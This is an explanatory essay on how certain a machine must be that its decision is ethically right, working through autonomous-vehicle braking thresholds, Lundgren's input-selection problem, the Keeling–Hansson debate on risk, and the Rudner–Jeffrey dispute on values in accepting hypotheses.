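# How certain must a machine be that its decision is ethically right?

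## What it means for a machine to be unsure of the right decision

In the ethics of machines, decisional uncertainty is uncertainty about whether a machine's decision is the ethically correct one. It arises wherever a machine acts on estimates and a mistake can hurt someone, as with autonomous vehicles, robots and the decision-support systems that doctors and officials consult. A simple example, used throughout, is a vehicle whose sensors register an unclear object on the road ahead, which could be a plastic bag or a person lying down. The vehicle can proceed or brake. If it proceeds and the way is clear, the passengers save a little time, which counts as a gain of 1. If it proceeds and a person is there, the result is a very large loss, L. Braking counts as 0. How sure must the vehicle be that the way is clear before it may proceed?

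In *Ethical machine decisions and the input-selection problem*, the philosopher Björn Lundgren (2021) asks how much it matters ethically that a machine can place a probability between 0.99 and 1 rather than only between 0.8 and 1. He had in mind a real crash in Arizona, where an automated test vehicle struck and killed a 49-year-old pedestrian. The system classified her first as a vehicle, then as "other", then as a bicycle, and did not place her in the vehicle's path until 1.5 seconds before the accident. The official investigation gave the probable cause as the human operator, who was looking at her phone. But the system had also made separate errors about what the object was and where it was going, so anyone who demands that such a system "be sure" has to specify what it should be sure of.

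### Where the doubt comes from

Lundgren distinguishes factual uncertainty, which is ignorance of the morally relevant facts of a situation or of the consequences of the options, from moral uncertainty, which is ignorance of which moral principles are correct. *Accounting for Context* (2026), a paper on giving AI systems moral views to act on, divides factual uncertainty further into doubt about the facts, about whether an act will have its intended effect, and about its consequences as a whole. The vehicle might be unsure whether the object is a person, whether its brakes will hold on a wet road, and what the driver behind will do.

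To decide how sure is sure enough, it is more useful to sort factual uncertainty by what information the machine has. In the easiest case, it knows the relevant probabilities. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 unclear objects on this road are people, that a person produces a blurred image of this kind half the time, and that anything else produces one a tenth of the time. Then 10 of the 20 people give the blurred image, and so do 98 of the 980 other objects. The probability that a blurred image shows a person is therefore 10 in 108, or about 9%, which is the result Bayes' rule gives. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026), a set of lecture notes for engineers, proves that a machine aiming for the best average result needs nothing from the image beyond such a probability.

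Often nobody knows the counts. The manufacturer may have collected them in another city, or collected too few. If the number of people per 1,000 unclear objects could be anything from 10 to 40, the same arithmetic gives a chance of between 5% and 17% that this one is a person, with no good reason to prefer any figure in that range. Simeone, following common usage, uses "epistemic" for doubt that comes from limited data and "aleatoric" for doubt that remains when all the frequencies are known. More data reduce epistemic doubt but not aleatoric doubt, though a sharper camera might reduce aleatoric doubt too, because it changes the observation itself.

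Missing and false information is worse, because it may not show up in any number the machine produces. Lundgren imagines a machine that applies the correct ethical theory perfectly but takes in only A and B, when the factors that can matter are A, B and C. It will give the same verdict on situations that differ only in C, even when they deserve different ones, and different verdicts on situations that differ in A and B but are ethically equivalent. He takes an example from the literature on car crashes. Suppose that a vehicle ought to spare a grandmother before a child, but a child before any other adult, and that its sensors cannot tell grandmothers from other adults. If it has to choose between a child and a grandmother, it will wrongly spare the child, even though it reasoned perfectly from the information it had.

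Designers can also leave out a possibility because they never thought of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls this unawareness and lists lacking a concept for the thing as one cause. If a vehicle's list of object types has no entry for a person on a low sledge, the vehicle will classify him as something else, possibly with high confidence.

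Moral uncertainty differs from factual uncertainty because no sensor can reduce it. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) uses an old puzzle to test a program that must handle both together. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and will probably die without it. His neighbour Carla has some in her house, which he has no permission to enter. Hal could in principle find out whether Carla needs the insulin herself, but a machine with all the facts about both households could still be unsure whether a man may steal to save his own life. The rest of this section covers only factual uncertainty, since how to weigh rival moral theories is a separate subject.

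### Right given the facts, right given the evidence

Even with the moral principles settled, "the right decision" has two meanings, and different acts can be right under each. In Derek Parfit's terms, an act is right in the fact-relative sense if it would be right for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts, and right in the evidence-relative sense if it is right given the evidence at hand. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine, *not knowing everything that matters*, gives an example where the two differ. A man takes candy from a baby and throws it in the dirt for his own amusement, unaware that the candy was poisoned. He has saved the baby's life, but given what he knew, he has behaved abominably. The essay also considers whether "wrong" has several senses or one sense that people apply to different bodies of information. It finds problems with both answers, but the distinction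 holds either way.

Parfit adds a belief-relative sense, which depends on what the agent believes. For machines, it is important to distinguish this from what the evidence supports. A badly trained vehicle might give the blurred object a 0.1% chance of being a person when the counts support 9%. Proceeding could then be right relative to the vehicle's belief but wrong relative to the evidence. The evidence has to be the standard, because otherwise a manufacturer could make its vehicles' decisions count as right by making the vehicles overconfident.

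In 1991, Frank Jackson published the standard example of how the right decision given the facts can differ from the right decision given the evidence. Jill, a physician, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without fully curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia assigns a value of +100 to a complete cure, +90 to a partial cure and −100 to death, and assumes that B and C are equally likely to be the cure.

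| | If B is the cure (0.5) | If C is the cure (0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | +90 | +90 | 90 |
| Drug B | +100 | −100 | 0 |
| Drug C | −100 | +100 | 0 |

The last column applies the orthodox theory of choice under uncertainty. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(option) = P(outcome 1) × U(outcome 1) + P(outcome 2) × U(outcome 2) + …

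For drug B, the total is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0. Under the theory, Jill should choose the option with the highest total, which is drug A. The utilities here represent how strong the reasons are for bringing about an outcome, and not necessarily happiness or any other single good, so someone who rejects utilitarianism can also use the formula, at least in simple cases.

Jill should prescribe drug A, even though it is certain not to be the best drug, since one of the other two, B or C, would cure John completely. She should still prescribe A if better evidence made B 90% likely to be the cure, because B's expected utility would rise only to 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80, below A's 90. So when the facts are uncertain, the action most likely to be right in the fact-relative sense is not always the one a person ought to choose.

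Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, makes the same point with a flooding mine. Closing one floodgate will save ten miners if they are in the first shaft and none if they are in the second. Closing another does the reverse, and closing a third saves nine wherever they are. If the evidence is evenly split, the rescuers ought to close the third gate, although with full knowledge they could have saved one more. (The structure seems to go back to a book by Donald Regan.) This early draft uses "objective" and "subjective" for what Parfit later called fact-relative and evidence-relative. Parfit also explains that the evidence must guide the choice because nobody can in practice tell the truth apart from what there is reason to believe, and so nobody can aim at one rather than the other. The same holds for a machine, which has access to the road only through its inputs, the data it takes in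 to reach a decision.

One can still doubt that expected utility always identifies what is right on the evidence, because calculating it requires probabilities. Smith (2011), in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*, describes a doctor, Harry, who has none. His patient has a tremor, and Harry can do nothing or choose between two treatments. The worst outcome has a value of −30 if he does nothing, −110 with one treatment and −160 with the other. A reliable colleague tells him that doing nothing does not have the highest expected value, without saying which treatment does. Smith thinks that a conscientious doctor would still do nothing, to avoid the risk that the patient loses a hand. If she is right, an act can be the one to choose on the evidence even when the agent knows that it does not maximise expected utility.

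Harry's rule, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, is a version of minimax. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) mentions minimax as an alternative to the usual practice in machine learning, which is to pick the action with the lowest average loss given one's beliefs. A vehicle that always followed Harry's rule would stop for every leaf, because the worst outcome of proceeding is always −L and the worst outcome of braking is 0.

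Kolker and colleagues also object to expected utility, because it forces all outcomes onto one scale. If an injury counts −10 and a death −100, ten injuries are as bad as one death, which few people believe. Their program instead checks, for each possible outcome, whether there would be reason to regret the decision *as it stood when the agent made it*. If a company funds research with a 50% chance of saving lives and the research fails, the company has nothing to regret by this test, because it accepted the risk when it chose. Like expected utility, the program still judges a decision by the evidence available at the time.

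### What "99% sure" can mean

Suppose a regulator requires a machine to be 99% sure that its decision is correct. On a fact-relative reading, the machine may take an option only if there is at least a 0.99 probability that no other option would have turned out better. Jill could never satisfy this rule, because drug A has a probability of 0 of being the best choice, drugs B and C have 0.5 each, and sending John home untreated also falls short of the threshold. The vehicle could proceed only when 99% sure that the way was clear, and brake only when 99% sure that somebody was there. With a 9% chance of a person it could do neither, although a moving vehicle has to do one or the other.

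The expected utilities leave no such gap. Set L at 1,000. Proceeding is then worth 0.91 × 1 − 0.09 × 1,000, or about −89, and braking is worth 0. The vehicle should brake, and it should do so although there is a 91% chance that the road was empty and the stop was for nothing. An auditor who scored each stop by what the object turned out to be would mark this vehicle wrong nine times in ten. Braking plays the part of drug A. Simeone's term for such an option is a "safe" action, one that gives up the best possible result in return for a guaranteed one. (Braking is perfectly safe only because the example says so. On a real road there may be a lorry behind.)

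A sensible demand for certainty must therefore use the evidence-relative reading, on which the machine should be sure that its choice is right *given its evidence*. Jill can be entirely sure of that. The figure of 0.99 then applies to the facts on which the choice depends, such as that nobody is lying in the road. Lundgren applies his own figures to a claim of this kind, that a person has some morally relevant property. How probable such a fact must be before the machine may act on it depends on how bad an error would be, and there is no reason to expect the answer to be 0.99 in every case.

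The evidence-relative reading, however, is too easy to satisfy with bad evidence. A vehicle with its cameras switched off could be quite certain that it ought to stand still. The vehicle that could not recognise a grandmother was also right given its evidence, but Lundgren still counts its decision as wrong, all things considered. For a person in an emergency there may be nothing more to say, since people mostly have to act on the evidence they find. But a machine's designers chose its evidence when they decided which sensors to fit and which data to collect, so we can ask whether they chose well.

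This is why Lundgren thinks that the ethics of machine decisions cannot stop at what the machine should do with the information it has. He breaks the problem into three linked questions:

1. What ought the machine to do, given its technical limits, and how must its makers build it if it is to reach the right decisions?
2. How much decisional uncertainty is acceptable, and what inputs does the machine need to get down to that level?
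3. What may its makers give up in order to reduce the uncertainty further?

He calls this set of questions the input-selection problem. His answer takes a side in a dispute over whether ethicists can work out what is right for cases of full knowledge and leave the uncertainty to a theory of rational choice. But both sides face these questions, and the answer to each depends on the answers to the others. For example, how fast the vehicle may drive depends on how reliably it can tell a person from a bag, which depends on its sensors and on the time it has to process their data. Better sensors cost money, and they also record everyone who walks past.

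## Whether uncertainty changes what is right

Much of the writing on how autonomous vehicles should crash begins with cases in which nothing is uncertain. A vehicle will hit either one person or five, the result of each manoeuvre is known, and the only question is what the vehicle ought to do. Lundgren uses "standard approach" for the view that ethicists can settle these idealised cases and leave uncertain ones to a theory of rational choice. He instead defends the "uncertainty approach", on which uncertainty itself partly determines whether an act is right or wrong, so ethicists have to evaluate it in the situation where it arises.

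If the standard approach is correct, we can calculate how certain a machine has to be from how bad a death is and how good it is to arrive a little earlier. If the uncertainty approach is correct, two people could agree about the value of every outcome and still disagree, on moral grounds, about whether the vehicle may proceed.

### Values first, risk afterwards

*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) defends the standard approach. Keeling uses "trolley case" to mean a vehicle's choice between two acts that have known consequences and that benefit and burden different people. The name comes from a puzzle about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Critics had objected that real collisions involve risk and that we can therefore learn little about them from trolley cases.

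Keeling answers with a model from decision theory. Suppose that a pedestrian is standing at the kerb as a vehicle approaches. There are two possible worlds, one in which she steps into the road and one in which she stays where she is, and the vehicle does not know which is the actual one. It can brake or carry on, and each act has a definite outcome in each world. A utility function gives every outcome a number for its moral value, and a credence function gives the vehicle's degree of belief in each world. A decision rule, such as maximising expected utility, then combines the two. With this model in place, his argument runs roughly as follows:

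1. Under risk, the moral value of an act depends on the values of its outcomes in the different possible worlds and on how likely those worlds are.
2. Nobody can combine the values of outcomes across worlds without first settling what those values are.
3. Which properties give an outcome its value (harm, fairness, responsibility and so on) is the same question whether or not the vehicle knows which world is actual.
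4. Trolley cases help to answer that question, because they let us vary one property at a time while everything else stays fixed.

Risk therefore adds a problem about how to reason across worlds, but no separate question about what has value.

One of Keeling's own cases illustrates the last step. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If the vehicle brakes, he will slide into the crowd and kill several people. If it accelerates into him, it will kill him but save the crowd. Keeling thinks that the vehicle may brake, although this leads to more deaths. If he is right, the amount of harm matters, but so does whether the vehicle does the harm or merely allows it. A utility function should record that difference, even when the motorcyclist is only 60% likely to reach the crowd. Keeling compares such cases to the ideal gas law in physics, which is useful even though no real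 gas is ideal.

Lundgren reads Keeling as endorsing expected utility maximisation. Keeling describes it only as the best-known decision rule, and the argument doesn't depend on it, because someone who prefers minimax also has to know which outcome is worst.

### What a risk does to the person who bears it

Keeling's targets included Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, who in 2016 had called reasoning about risk "categorically different" from reasoning about known facts. In the passage Keeling quotes, they argue that the concepts involved license very different inferences and that a risk of harm has a different metaphysical status from an actual harm. Both points are true, but neither refutes Keeling. A lottery ticket is a different kind of thing from a prize, but one can still work out a fair price for the ticket from the prizes and the odds. To defeat the standard approach, its critics have to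 show that such a calculation leaves out something morally important.

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, disputes the assumption behind Keeling's opening step. According to conventional decision theory, if we know the values of outcomes X and Y, we can derive the value of a 50% chance of X and a 50% chance of Y. Hansson thinks this is grossly misleading, because a person's views about outcomes that are certain may be compatible with several conflicting sets of views about risky ones. Judgements about certain outcomes are also not always more reliable, since in many areas of life we have far more experience of uncertain prospects. He would rather adjust both kinds of judgement to each other than derive one from the other.

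Hansson's best example is a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who will have a 0.9 probability of dying in an explosion just after he finishes the job. Or the manager can release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.001 probability of dying. Expected deaths are 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if the gas is released, so a manager minimising expected deaths would send him in. Hansson holds that a rational decision-maker may refuse to do so, because it would be unfair to put so much of the risk on one person.

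Not everyone will share this judgement. Ten deaths are a lot to accept for the sake of fairness, and the neighbours may object. But Hansson needs only the weaker claim, which seems right, that someone who refuses to send the repairman has not necessarily made a mistake in reasoning. A manager who does send him also seems to owe him something, such as an explanation, even if he comes out unhurt.

On the road, the stakes are usually smaller and the choices much more frequent. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) points out that travel at a reasonable speed carries some risk even with perfect sensing and hardware that never fails, and that an automated vehicle must continuously decide how to allocate this risk. Imagine a vehicle with one passenger overtaking a cyclist on a narrow road. If it passes close to the cyclist, he has a 3 in a million chance of being killed, and the passenger,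 who is further from the oncoming traffic, has a 1 in a million chance. If it moves out, the figures are reversed. The total is 4 in a million either way, so expected deaths alone give no reason to choose one over the other. But there is still a reason for the vehicle to move out, because the passenger chose the journey and benefits from it, while the cyclist gets nothing from it.

The reason might disappear if the cyclist had swerved across the road without looking. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, reports that Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm think that responsibility for a dangerous situation affects who should bear the risk of resolving it. In the usual trolley cases, everyone in danger is equally innocent, so responsibility never comes up. Keeling grants that trolley cases leave out responsibility, along with special obligations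 such as those a manufacturer might have to its passengers, but he denies that this makes the properties they do reveal any less relevant.

Hansson starts with the person who bears the risk. He says everyone has a prima facie right (one that holds unless something overrides it) not to have others expose them to a risk of harm. The right cannot be absolute, because then nobody could drive in a town where anyone else lived. So he tries out a series of conditions for overriding it.

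The simplest condition for exposing people to risk is that the benefits must outweigh the risks, whoever receives them. Hansson rejects this because it would allow a polluting factory to make its neighbours ill for small gains to the rest of Sweden. Requiring every exposure to bring a greater benefit to the person exposed would stop almost all traffic, since a stranger's journey through Stockholm is of no use to Hansson. It helps to allow exchanges, in which I accept the risk from your driving and you accept the risk from mine. But many exchanges are less direct, as when one factory endangers you while making a product I use, and another endangers me while making a product you use. Hansson therefore requires whole systems of risk-taking, rather than single risks, to benefit each person exposed. Even this would permit a society in which a lower class did all the dangerous work and ended up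 only slightly better off than it would be outside society. He therefore adds a requirement of justice, so that others may expose a person to a risk only if it belongs to a wider social practice of risk-taking that is equitable and benefits her.

He calls the proposal preliminary, and for a machine it is very incomplete. We might use it to conclude that a pedestrian who never uses autonomous vehicles has a complaint if they make her streets more dangerous and give her nothing in return, but we cannot use it to work out how fast a particular vehicle should pass her. It does explain why the same probability of the same injury can be acceptable for one person and unacceptable for another.

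### Speed, missing inputs and imaginary machines

The first of Lundgren's three arguments for the uncertainty approach is that people disagree morally about risk itself. They disagree about whether there is a right against exposure to risk or only consequences count, and about whether it matters if the people who run the risks also get the rewards. On the standard approach, ethicists are supposed to have answered every moral question before they consider risk, but they cannot have answered these questions by then.

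Lundgren uses speed as an example. How fast a vehicle ought to drive depends on how well it can tell pedestrians from trees, dogs and other vehicles, so he argues that we have to decide how much uncertainty about such things is acceptable in the situation. The example is weaker than the point it is meant to support. Suppose that driving at 50 km/h rather than 30 is worth 1 to the passengers, that someone steps into the road on one trip in 100, that hitting them is a loss of 1,000, and that the vehicle can always stop in time at 30. If at 50 it fails to recognise one person in 100 in time, the expected loss is 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.1, which is less than the gain of 1, so it should drive at 50. If it fails to recognise 20 in 100, the expected loss is 2, so it should slow down. The right speed changes with the vehicle's ability to recognise people, as Lundgren says, but the standard approach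 already accounts for this.

The calculation depends on the moral assumption about risk that the passengers' time may be weighed against the pedestrians' lives in this way, even though the pedestrians gain nothing from the trip. Hansson rejects this assumption, so the speed example supports Lundgren only with the help of something like Hansson's view. Lundgren mentions a middle position in a footnote but sets it aside for simplicity. On this view, the evaluation of risk is a moral matter, but ethicists can settle it once, in general terms, and then apply the result everywhere. Moral disagreement about risk shows that we need an ethics of risk, but not that we need a new judgement for each road.

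The Arizona crash that Lundgren cites can be read in both ways. In Tempe in 2018, an experimental Uber vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she was crossing the street. According to Nyholm, she was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The US National Transportation Safety Board gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but the system had also failed to identify Herzberg and predict her path in time. A defender of the standard approach could blame bad estimates for the system's part in the crash. When a vehicle keeps relabelling an object, that is good evidence that its estimates of what the object is and where it is going are uncertain. If the system had given proper weight to the possibility of a person crossing, and its makers had set the loss high enough, braking earlier might well have had the higher expected utility.

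Somebody had also decided that a system with these abilities could be tested on public streets, with a human operator as the safeguard. Even if the tests were expected to save more lives in the long run than they put at risk, the people who crossed those streets bore a risk for benefits that would go largely to others. Whether that was acceptable is a moral question about how risk is distributed, and more accurate estimates by the vehicle would not have answered it.

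Lundgren's argument from missing inputs concerns a machine that reasons perfectly from factors A and B when C matters too. His example is a vehicle that wrongly spares a child rather than a grandmother because it cannot tell grandmothers from other adults. The standard approach can handle this case as he describes it. If sparing a grandmother is worth 3, a child 2 and any other adult 1, and one adult in five on this road is a grandmother, then sparing an unidentified adult is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 on average. That is less than 2, so the vehicle should spare the child. This choice will be wrong in the fact-relative sense one time in five, but it is always right given the vehicle's evidence. If more than half of the adults were grandmothers, the vehicle should spare the adult instead. As long as the designers know that C matters and how common it is, they can average over it, even if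 they decide against the facial recognition that might detect it.

They cannot do this for a factor that has never occurred to them, or for information that no one suspects is false. Nyholm describes a 2016 crash in which a Tesla in "autopilot" mode hit a white truck that its sensors had not properly distinguished from the bright sky, killing the man in the car. If the sensors never registered the truck as an object, the vehicle had nothing to be uncertain about, and a better decision rule would have made no difference. Tesla promised to improve the sensors.

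Lundgren anticipates the reply that there may be other rational principles for such "unknown unknowns". Designers could, for instance, make a vehicle slow down whenever an image fits none of its categories well. They would then have to decide how much it should slow down, weighing the passengers' delay against protecting other people from dangers that nobody can list or assign probabilities to. Lundgren thinks it hard to see how anyone could choose such a principle without making an ethical judgement, and I know of no calculation that could replace that judgement.

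 The argument from missing inputs is therefore at its strongest where nobody can put numbers on what is missing.

The remaining argument concerns what Lundgren calls the science-fiction presumption, the habit of giving imaginary vehicles abilities that real ones lack. His example is Derek Leben's assumption that a vehicle can estimate each person's likelihood of survival in each outcome. Leben's algorithm then selects the act that gives the worst-off person the best chance. Suppose that swerving gives the passenger a 0.9 chance of survival and a pedestrian 0.4, while braking gives the passenger 0.6 and the pedestrian 0.5. The algorithm selects braking, because it raises the lowest chance of survival from 0.4 to 0.5. A vehicle without a count of the people in front of it has no such figures to compare, so the algorithm offers it little guidance.

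Keeling agrees with this criticism of Leben, so it does not count against his own view. He distinguishes a decision procedure, which is a method of deliberating, from a criterion of rightness, which explains why acts are right. He thinks trolley cases help with the criterion, and that engineers and philosophers can then work out together what it implies for a design. Lundgren answers that principles drawn from imaginary machines may not fit the best technology available, and that the choice of technology needs its own moral evaluation. Two engineers could accept the same criterion and still disagree about which sensors to fit, but this is compatible with Keeling's view of where the criterion comes from. Lundgren's argument adds little for anyone not already persuaded by the other two arguments.

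### If imposing a risk counts as an outcome

Keeling has a better defence than any of these replies. He defines "outcomes" in the broadest possible sense, to include facts about what kinds of act someone has performed as well as physical consequences. His example is the difference between killing a pedestrian and allowing her to die, but the same approach works for risk. If it is wrong to expose a cyclist to danger for a passenger's convenience, then "the vehicle exposed the cyclist to danger" can be part of the outcome, with a negative value, even when the cyclist is unhurt. The utility function can also include fairness in who bears the risk.

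Hansson's factory shows what this involves if we measure everything in deaths and call the wrong of ordering one man into a 90% chance of dying F. Sending him is then as bad as 0.9 + F deaths, and releasing the gas is still as bad as 10, if we ignore any wrong to the neighbours. Expected utility can therefore accommodate Hansson's verdict that the manager should release the gas, but only if the unfairness is worse than 9.1 deaths. Some who share the verdict will find that figure absurd. Others will say that fairness to the repairman should never be traded against deaths at a fixed rate.

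The formula is also much less useful as a guide now. It favours releasing the gas if F is large and sending the man if F is small, so the moral judgement lies entirely in choosing F, and the formula does not determine that value. It still requires some consistency, since a manager who uses one value of F today must use it in similar cases tomorrow.

Nor can trolley cases. Return to the pedestrian at the kerb, and let p be the probability that she steps out. Carrying on is worth 1 if she stays where she is and −L if she does not, and R(p) is the wrong of exposing her to the risk, which she suffers in either case:

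EU(carry on) = (1 − p) × 1 − p × L − R(p)

When p is 0 there is no risk, so R is 0. When p is 1 the harm is certain, and whatever wrong the vehicle does her is already part of L. Those are the only two values of p that occur in a case of full knowledge. Everything between them, which is where real vehicles operate, remains open. If p is 1 in 10,000 and L is 1,000, carrying on is worth about 0.9 before we subtract R. Two people who agree on every idealised case could still disagree about whether R(p) is larger than 0.9, and so about whether the vehicle should brake. (The unclear object on the road conceals this problem. If it turns out to be a plastic bag, there was nobody there to expose.)

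Defining outcomes broadly therefore saves the formula but undermines Keeling's claim that the question of value is the same with and without risk. If imposing risk is bad in itself, cases without risk cannot reveal this. His main conclusion still holds, because he argued only that trolley cases are relevant and accepts that they cannot supply the entire answer. But the stronger view that ethicists can finish their work on idealised cases and leave the rest to decision theory does not hold. Lundgren notes that Keeling himself seems to have taken a different perspective in his 2020 doctoral thesis. Nyholm, by contrast, has become somewhat more receptive to trolley cases, and by 2023 he recommended using them as one method among several.

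The remaining disagreement is about whether a general theory could determine R in advance. A defender of the middle position would look for a function of the probability, the severity of the harm, who benefits and who consented, which gives the same answer whenever these are the same. Hansson's condition suggests that such a function would need a great deal of information about the society around the road, including what the pedestrian gets in return for the risks she bears. For dangers that the designers have not thought of, they would also have no p to put into the function.

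## How sure is sure enough when errors have a price

Suppose that the vehicle does have a reliable probability for the unclear object ahead, and that everyone agrees on L, the loss if it drives into a person. Leave aside for now any separate wrong in exposing someone to a risk. We can then work out how sure the vehicle has to be. Let p be the probability that the way is clear. (In the last section, p was the chance that a pedestrian steps out.) Proceeding gains 1 with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p, while braking is worth 0, so proceeding is better when

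p × 1 − (1 − p) × L > 0

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (L + 1) > L, and therefore

p > L/(L + 1)

The right-hand side is the threshold that p has to exceed before the vehicle may proceed. It rises with the loss:

| Loss L | Threshold for p | Chance of a person at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 in 4 |
| 50 | about 0.980 | 1 in 51 |
| 1,000 | about 0.999 | 1 in 1,001 |

A loss of 3 might suit a delivery robot that moves at walking pace and would only bump into someone's leg, while a loss of 1,000 might suit a car at speed. At 95% certainty that the way is clear, the robot should go on and the car should stop. No single threshold, 0.99 or any other, is right for both. Lundgren mentions in a note that such a threshold should perhaps depend on the context, and the formula shows how.

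The threshold also depends on the gain from proceeding, G, and equals L/(L + G). If a lorry is following closely, a needless emergency stop may be much worse than a short delay, which would raise G. If G is 20 and L is still 1,000, the threshold falls from 0.999 to about 0.980.

All this assumes that the vehicle can treat each decision separately. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, a 2025 paper on programs that sort cases into two classes, distinguishes independent decisions from those with a fixed quota. A clinic with ten free appointments may give them to the ten patients most likely to be ill, whatever the tenth patient's chance of being ill. A vehicle has no quota of stops, so the formula applies to it.

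### One bar for every decision

An older idea is to fix one level of certainty and use it everywhere. In *The Art of Conjecturing* (1713), the Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli called something "morally certain" if its probability, such as 999/1000, is so close to complete certainty that nobody can perceive the difference. Since complete certainty is rare, he thought people have to treat what is morally certain as absolutely certain. He therefore suggested that the authorities set the threshold, perhaps at 99/100 or 999/1000, so that a judge would have, in Sheynin's translation, "firm indications to conform with when pronouncing a sentence".

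Bernoulli's example of a murder case shows why a judge might need a fixed threshold of certainty. Titius was murdered on the road. Maevius was known to hate him, travelled the same road that day, turned pale under questioning and had a bloodstained weapon in his house. A judge who disliked Maevius could convict him on this evidence, then call the same evidence too weak against a friend. A fixed threshold would require him to treat both men alike, and everyone would know in advance how much proof a conviction requires, though he could still cheat by misstating the probability. A fixed threshold for machines would have similar advantages. A regulator could test every vehicle against 0.99, and a manufacturer could not lower the standard to make its vehicles faster.

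A single bar will be wrong for most decisions. Solving L/(L + 1) = 0.99 gives L = 99, so a bar of 0.99 is correct only where an error is 99 times as bad as a needless stop. At p = 0.9, it would stop the delivery robot, although going on is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. At p = 0.995, it would let the car proceed, although the expected result is 0.995 × 1 − 0.005 × 1,000, or about −4. The bar does not even make treatment fully equal. Two defendants who face the same bar run the same risk of a wrongful conviction at that bar, but one who faces hanging has more to lose than one who faces a fine.

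### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

In the 1950s, philosophers of science disagreed about whether the person who assesses the evidence should be weighing the cost of errors at all. Richard Rudner, in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), argued that scientists cannot avoid it:

1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
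3. How strong it has to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
4. Scientists therefore make ethical judgements as part of their scientific work.

Rudner argued that scientists make value judgements as part of the scientific method. Earlier writers had pointed out that scientists make such judgements when they choose which problems to study, but their opponents could answer that this choice comes before the science starts.

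His examples come from quality control. We should be much surer before accepting that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had asked themselves the question in this form.

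In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgement. He concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses, but should state how probable they are on the evidence and let other people decide what to do.

His reason was that the same hypothesis can have many uses. Suppose that a sample from a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus, which makes it 99.9% probable that the entire batch is safe. If the patient is a pet monkey, using an unsafe batch might be 100 times as bad as wasting a safe one, so the vet should be about 99% sure before using it. If the patient is a child, it might be 100,000 times as bad, and the physician should be about 99.999% sure. The vet should therefore use the vaccine, but the physician should not. A scientist who declares the batch safe, or unsafe, will mislead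 one of them. Always applying the strictest standard doesn't help, because the vet would then throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. If the scientist reports the probability instead, the vet and the physician can each apply their own threshold.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.999 accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 0.999, and so still makes a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. He allowed that such difficulties might be fatal to it, though he denied that they could save Rudner's. Someone who reports a probability does seem to have had to decide to stop collecting data and rely on a method. But reporting a probability leaves more open than accepting a hypothesis,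 since the physician can ask for another test before she acts on the report.

### Machines that act and machines that advise

At any given probability p, the vehicle must either brake or proceed, because it cannot leave the decision to somebody else. The value of p at which it switches from one to the other is its threshold, even if nobody chose that value.

Engineers who do not choose a threshold may get one by default. According to *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025), machine learning practitioners usually put a case in the positive class if its probability is at least 0.5. The paper describes this as a convention that is well motivated only if both kinds of error are equally bad and the prediction model is correctly specified. For the vehicle, a threshold of 0.5 means L = 1, which treats hitting a person and stopping for a plastic bag as equally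 bad.

Jeffrey's argument does not conflict with this. He allowed scientists to decide separately for each use of a hypothesis, and a vehicle on a road is deciding about one use. He also pointed out that acting differs from betting, since someone who bets on whether the ice on a lake will hold can adjust the stake to how sure he is, but he cannot fall in only part of the way if he steps onto it. Bernoulli has a rule for such cases, separate from his fixed bar. When an action cannot wait, we should choose the safer or more probable option, even if it is not good in itself. A man trapped by a fire should jump from a lower floor rather than from the roof, without first asking whether he is morally certain to survive.

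Jeffrey's advice to report probabilities is still useful inside the vehicle. Suppose one program identifies objects and another decides how to drive, and the manufacturer uses the same identifying program in cars and delivery robots. Suppose also that this program reports only the label "clear" when the probability that an object is not a person is above 0.75. That threshold is correct for the robot, but the car will drive at objects that have a 20% chance of being people. If the program reports the probability instead, each machine can apply its own threshold, as the vet and the physician did.

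A machine that only advises can more easily justify withholding a decision when it doesn't know the cost of an error. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) includes exercises that make this a rule. In one, a language model considers an intervention that takes about 45 minutes. It is told the cost of failing to intervene when necessary but not the cost of intervening needlessly. The correct answer is to report a probability, point out the missing cost and make no decision. In another, the model estimates whether a worn industrial machine will fail, and is given an insurance premium but not the cost of an uninsured failure. Again it should make no decision, because the threshold for acting can't be calculated without both costs.

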